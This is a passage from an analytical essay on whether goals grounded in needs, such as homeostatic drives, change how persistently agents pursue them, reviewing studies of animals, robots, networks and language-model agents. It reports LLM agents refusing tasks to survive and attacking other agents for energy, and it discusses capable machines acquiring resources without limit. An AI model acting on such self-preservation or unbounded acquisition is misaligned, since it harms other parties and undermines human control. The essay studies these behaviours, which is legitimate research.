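Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give a formula for goals that end in satiation. Homeostasis is the regulation of internal conditions, such as temperature and blood sugar, within narrow bounds. Each condition has a set point, its ideal level. The agent's drive measures how far its conditions are from their set points, and its reward is the amount by which an action reduces the drive:

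drive = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

reward = drive before − drive after

Here h₁ is the current level of the first condition and h₁* is its set point. n and m determine how steeply the drive grows with distance from the set point. If there is only one condition, and n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square of that distance.

Suppose the set point for energy is 50, the agent is at 30, and each item of food adds 10. The last column is for an agent that earns a flat 10 points per item.

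| Item eaten | Energy afterwards | Drive afterwards | Reward | Flat-rate reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 30 | 400 | – | – |
| First | 40 | 100 | 300 | 10 |
| Second | 50 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Third | 60 | 100 | −100 | 10 |

The homeostatic agent eats two items and stops, because a third would lower its score by 100 points. The flat-rate agent has as much reason to eat the thousandth item as the first. A designer assigned both goals, and the agents could have the same search and planning abilities, so the difference in their behavior comes from the form of the goal.

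The agent also has to value early rewards more than late ones. Without this discounting, it could eat a third item, burn it off and still earn 300 + 100 − 100 + 100 = 400 points, the same as if it had stopped at two. If rewards lose 10% of their value with each step of delay, stopping earns 390 points and overeating earns about 382. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with discounting, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps the agent closest to its set points over time.

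An agent whose goal has an upper limit can still be hard to stop before it reaches that limit. In this example, a food item is worth 20x − 100 points, where x is how far the agent's energy is below the set point. If someone blocks the agent's food until its energy falls from 30 to 10, the next item becomes worth 700 points instead of 300. Suppose each attempt to get food loses the agent 50 points and succeeds one time in ten. At an energy of 30, an attempt brings in 30 points on average, which is less than the 50 it loses. At 10, it brings in 70, so an agent that had given up would start trying again.

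Animals behave similarly. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which rats had to work harder for each successive reward, and hungrier rats kept going longer. Missing a meal presumably doesn't change a rat's abilities much, so the result counts against any version of the power thesis that ignores stopping rules. But the experimenters varied how strong the need was, not where it came from, and the formula gives a program without a body the same tendency.

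The formula also makes needs compete. If the agent is 30 units short of water as well, the first item of food is worth only about 79 points instead of 300, while 10 units of water are worth about 419. The agent therefore interrupts its search for food to get water, without anyone telling it to.

### When a need and its pursuit come apart

A real need doesn't always drive an animal towards whatever would satisfy it. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water. The key then stopped working, and a new one delivered water either into the animal's mouth or straight into its stomach. Animals that could drink the water soon switched to the new key, but those that would have received it in the stomach showed no interest, although the key delivered the same amount.

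Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals use something's taste and feel to estimate how much it will reduce a need. That estimate serves as a proxy reward, and it can be too high. For example, animals seek out saccharine, which has no calories. Stimulating the brain's reward circuits can also make them eat long after they have met their energy requirements, so even a living creature can persistently pursue something it doesn't need.

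To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus for very tasty food. With a bonus of 150 points per item, the third item in the example is worth 50 points instead of −100, so the agent eats it. The fourth would be worth −150, so the agent stops after three. The agent trades its limit for pleasure, as *Agency and Architectural Limits* says optimizers do, but this model describes an animal.

### Does staying alive favour limited goals?

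Too much food, heat or water harms an organism, just as too little does. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, point out that overshooting a biological goal damages the thing the organism was pursuing. A body also has to regulate many conditions at once. So a system that has to maintain itself will probably end up with several goals, each with an upper limit and each able to interrupt the others. If so, a goal's origin indirectly affects how stubbornly the system pursues it, which is the shaping version of the origin thesis. A self-maintaining machine would stop and switch goals more often than one rewarded at a flat rate.

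But needs come back after they are met. An agent with enough energy soon uses some of it and has to start looking again, whereas checkmate ends a chess game for good. An agent that plans ahead may also act before it needs anything. In another experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, animals received the same signal before each daily injection of alcohol, which lowered their body temperature. Over eight days, they learned to counteract the drop when the signal came, before their temperature had fallen.

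With this kind of foresight, an agent could pursue a limited need without limit. A squirrel can eat only so much today but may store nuts for months. Pihlakas and Kuriakose similarly distinguish biological end goals, which have an upper limit, from the means to them, which have no limit even though each extra unit is worth less than the last. A very capable machine that wanted to be certain of having enough electricity for the next century might therefore acquire almost as much as one that wanted unlimited electricity.

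A machine can also have a limited goal without doing anything to maintain itself, because engineers can give it one, as they do with every thermostat.

### Needs that helped with the task

*Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (Di Paolo, 2000) describes one of the earliest experiments on this question. Di Paolo evolved simulated robots to approach a series of lights and to keep the activity of their artificial neurons within set bounds. Whenever a neuron's activity went out of bounds, its connections could change.

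Di Paolo then swapped the robots' left and right vision. *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes* (2010) describes this as a minimal model of a psychological experiment in which a person adapted to a similar change. Di Paolo's robots recovered their ability to seek the light, whereas a robot with fixed connections would presumably keep steering the wrong way.

Tenacity increased here, because the robot reached the same goal despite an obstacle that appeared only after evolution had finished. The bounds on its neurons worked as a failure detector, and the changes in its connections worked as a search for something that succeeded. Both are parts of the replanning loop that the power thesis relies on. The robot's need may have helped only by supplying these parts, which an engineer could build in without calling anything a need.

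In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) criticise robots like this one for being homeostatic only from the "outside-in". Designers had set the robots to keep certain arbitrary values within a range. Man and colleagues thought the robots' own functioning wasn't exposed to the consequences of their actions, and they tried to build a network that was vulnerable to its own mistakes.

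Their network recognises handwritten digits. Each digit can change the network's learning rate, which is how much the network adjusts itself after each example. Digits 0 to 4 lower the rate and digits 5 to 9 raise it. At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the network can accept or reject the current digit's effect. To decide, it simulates itself at the new rate on recent images and accepts if the simulation classifies them more accurately.

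The researchers then made the task harder by repeatedly swapping the labels of two digits, so that, for example, 0s counted as 9s and 9s as 0s. They compared the network with one whose learning rate stayed constant and one whose rate changed at random, and ran each type 20 times.

| Condition | Constant learning rate | Network with the built-in need |
|---|---|---|
| No swaps | Most accurate | Slightly less accurate |
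| Up to about 10 swaps per pass through the images | Still good | Only slightly less accurate |
| 500 swaps per pass | Close to guessing | Kept learning and improving |

The need slightly worsened the network's performance when nothing changed but greatly improved it when the labels changed constantly. When turbulent and calm periods alternated, the network quickly raised its learning rate in the turbulent ones but hardly lowered it when calm returned.

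Man and colleagues credit the advantage to having "skin in the game", but their comparison doesn't isolate this. The constant-rate network had nothing at stake, but it also couldn't adjust its learning rate. The random network could change its rate but couldn't test whether a change would help. The comparison lacks a network that runs the same simulations but can raise or lower its rate at any time, without depending on a digit. That network would have more options and nothing at stake, and it would probably do at least as well.

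Misreading a digit also seems to have smaller consequences for the network than the researchers intended. In their published pseudocode, the learning rate changes by the effect the network predicted, even if the prediction was wrong, so mistaking a 3 for an 8 doesn't expose the network to an unexpected effect. The researchers also didn't compare their network with Adam, a standard method that automatically adjusts the size of a network's learning steps.

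So tenacity rose in this experiment as well, but probably because the network could search for a better learning rate. Research on self-regulating networks has continued, for example in *Multi-Scale Temporal Homeostasis Enables Efficient and Robust Neural Networks* (2026), which cites Man and colleagues. Without the missing comparison, no one could attribute a gain in robustness from such designs to a need.

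### A task that could be fatal

In both of those experiments, meeting the need helped with the task. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested what happens when the need and the task conflict. They put language-model agents on a simulated 30-by-30 grid with scattered sources of energy. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put. An agent that ran out died, and the program removed it. The prompts included these rules but no instruction to survive.

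In one experiment, the prompt told agents to go north and collect some treasure within 20 steps. The safe version had a clear path. In the other version, the agents had to cross a poisonous area, and the prompt warned that an agent stepping on it would die soon. These are the shares of trials in which agents complied:

| Model | Safe path | Poisoned path |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% |
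| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50% | 33.3% |

Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, so each model probably had six trials on each path. With so few, a fall from six successes to two could be chance for any one model. Across all eight models, though, compliance would have fallen from 45 of 48 trials to 31, which is very unlikely to be chance.

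Several models therefore pursued the assigned task less persistently and acted more to stay alive. GPT-4o often stopped or turned back at the edge of the poison. Di Paolo expected roughly this of a robot that might overheat while working. The three models that always complied kept pursuing a goal from a prompt even when this meant dying in the simulation. Masumori and Ikegami describe these as larger models with stronger goal-directed behaviour, which fits the power thesis, although nobody controlled for other differences between the models.

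It is less clear that the others valued survival for its own sake. The agents that complied averaged about 7 steps of progress north on the poisoned path, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe one, which suggests the poison often killed them before they reached the treasure. An agent that cared only about the treasure might also have refused to cross, because dying on the way would keep it from collecting the treasure. A better test would use a poison that works only after the agent has the treasure. An agent that valued survival only as a means to the treasure would then have no reason to refuse.

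A second experiment raises doubts about whether the need was real. Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and nothing to eat. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the researchers added one sentence telling it that it was a player in a simulation game. Calling the situation a game would not remove a real need such as hunger. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials under both prompts, and Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and usually shared its energy.

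Masumori and Ikegami consider the attacks evidence of "genuine survival instincts" and trace them to training on human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival. If they are right about the source, the agents' concern for survival is a derived goal, learned from text by people who had needs, and the energy level in the prompt only gave the models an occasion to act on it.

### Limited goals that ran away

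The homeostatic agent in the worked example stops because its reward turns negative. Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested whether language models also stop when they get the same kind of feedback in words. In the simplest test, a model has to keep one quantity close to a target while random events push it up and down. At each of 100 steps, the model decides how much to add and then learns its reward, which falls if the quantity is too high or too low. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each did ten trials and largely succeeded.

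Both models had trouble when they had to regulate two quantities instead of one. They often did well for a while, then kept adding to one quantity long after it had passed its target. The quantities were independent, so the models could in principle have treated each as they had treated the single one.

In one trial, GPT-4o mini was already about 300 units over the target for its second quantity at step 30. It should have added nothing, but it added 15 units, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount with a few interruptions. By step 99 it was adding 325 units at a time and was nearly 11,000 over. Under the squared-distance formula, that last addition alone would have lowered the score by about 7 million points.

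In some trials the models succeeded to the end. But Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that once the runaway behaviour started, the models usually didn't recover. Sometimes they also stopped correcting the other quantity when it drifted. The models still had plenty of room in their context windows (the text a model can take in at once) when they failed.

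GPT-4o mini's persistence may not have been tenacity, since each repeated action took it further from its assigned target. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that a confused model may fall back on maximizing one thing, in which case it was tenacious about a different goal. They also suggest that models may copy the pattern of their own recent actions, and a model that was only copying had no goal. Disabling the usual way of adding units and offering another could distinguish these explanations. A model maximizing units would use the new method, but one copying itself would have no reason to.

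Putting a limit in the instructions doesn't give the system a stopping rule. Keramati and Gutkin's agents learn from their rewards, so overshooting makes them less likely to overshoot again. The language models only read about their losses, and their weights didn't change. Adding a second limited goal made runaway pursuit more likely in these tests, although it was expected to make it less likely because one need interrupts another in an animal. Both language models were small and have since been replaced by newer ones, so the results may not hold for current agents.

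### Equal behaviour, different insides

Some researchers look for a system's own goals in its internal structure instead of its needs. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) compares two animats, or simulated animals, that evolved under the same selection rule. Animats in the experiment had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Each had a brain of at most eight parts, including two sensors and two motors. After 60,000 generations, 13 of 50 populations had produced an animat that never made a mistake.

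In seven of those 13, signals ran only from sensors to motors. In the other six, some parts of the brain also fed back into one another. Albantakis analyses the difference with integrated information theory, which uses a number called Φ (phi) to measure roughly how much a system's parts constrain one another. The calculation finds what the system loses when it is divided in the least damaging way. The one-way brains have a Φ of zero. A brain with feedback can contain a small core with a Φ above zero, which, under the theory, is a single entity with its own causal borders.

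Both kinds of animat had perfect scores, so this difference didn't affect their performance. In Albantakis's view, a goal could be meaningful only to the kind with feedback, and you can't tell which kind an animat is by watching it. But she doesn't claim that even the animats with feedback have goals of their own, because she thinks animats are a long way from being agents with intentions.

The comparison may also have missed a difference in tenacity, because both animats had perfect scores and neither faced new obstacles such as a broken sensor. In a harder version of the task that required more memory, evolution favoured brains with more feedback. Albantakis explains that these brains need fewer parts and connections and adapt more flexibly, although a one-way brain with enough parts and time could in theory do any task. This is an advantage in optimization power, and it didn't depend on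 the animats having anything at stake.

### Would any of these needs be the machine's own?

How much we can learn about origin from the five experiments depends on what makes a need the system's own. Pihlakas and Kuriakose's language models had limits to respect, while Man and colleagues wanted failure to impair the system's ability to function. Enactivists hold that a need is the system's own only if the system's existence is precarious.

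| System | Does it have a limit to respect? | Does failure impair its own working? | Do its parts decay if it stops? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-seeking robot | Yes | Debatable | No |
| Digit-reading network | Not a fixed one | Partly, by design | No |
| Block-catching animats | No | No | No |
| Agents in the survival simulation | Yes | They are removed, but the model is unharmed | No |
| Language models with two targets | Yes | No | No |
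| Living cell | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the machines had a self-grounded goal by the enactivist standard. In Masumori and Ikegami's simulation, an agent loses energy because a program subtracts 1 or 2 from a number, and pausing the agent for a month would not change its energy level.

The objection is reasonable, but it also limits what enactivists can conclude. If a programmed variable can't be a need, then neither the recovery of Di Paolo's robot nor the success of Man and colleagues' network is evidence that needs make a system more tenacious. A defender of the origin thesis can't count these results as support while dismissing the runaway language models as mere programs. A supporter of the power thesis can't use the experiments to show that real needs make no difference either, because on this view the machines had no real needs.

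Researchers could test the remaining claim only by comparing two equally capable robots, one of which really decays. Until someone builds such a pair, the claim is no reason to expect existing machines to give up easily. Programmed needs have already changed how machines behave, and an observer might not be able to tell them from real needs by behaviour alone.

Enactivists could make their view more testable by saying in advance which behaviour a programmed need can't produce. They might predict that no machine with stable parts will recover from as many unfamiliar injuries as an animal with a similar range of actions. A machine that recovered from as many would count against their view. If they instead reclassified each success as an imitation of purpose, no result could count against it.
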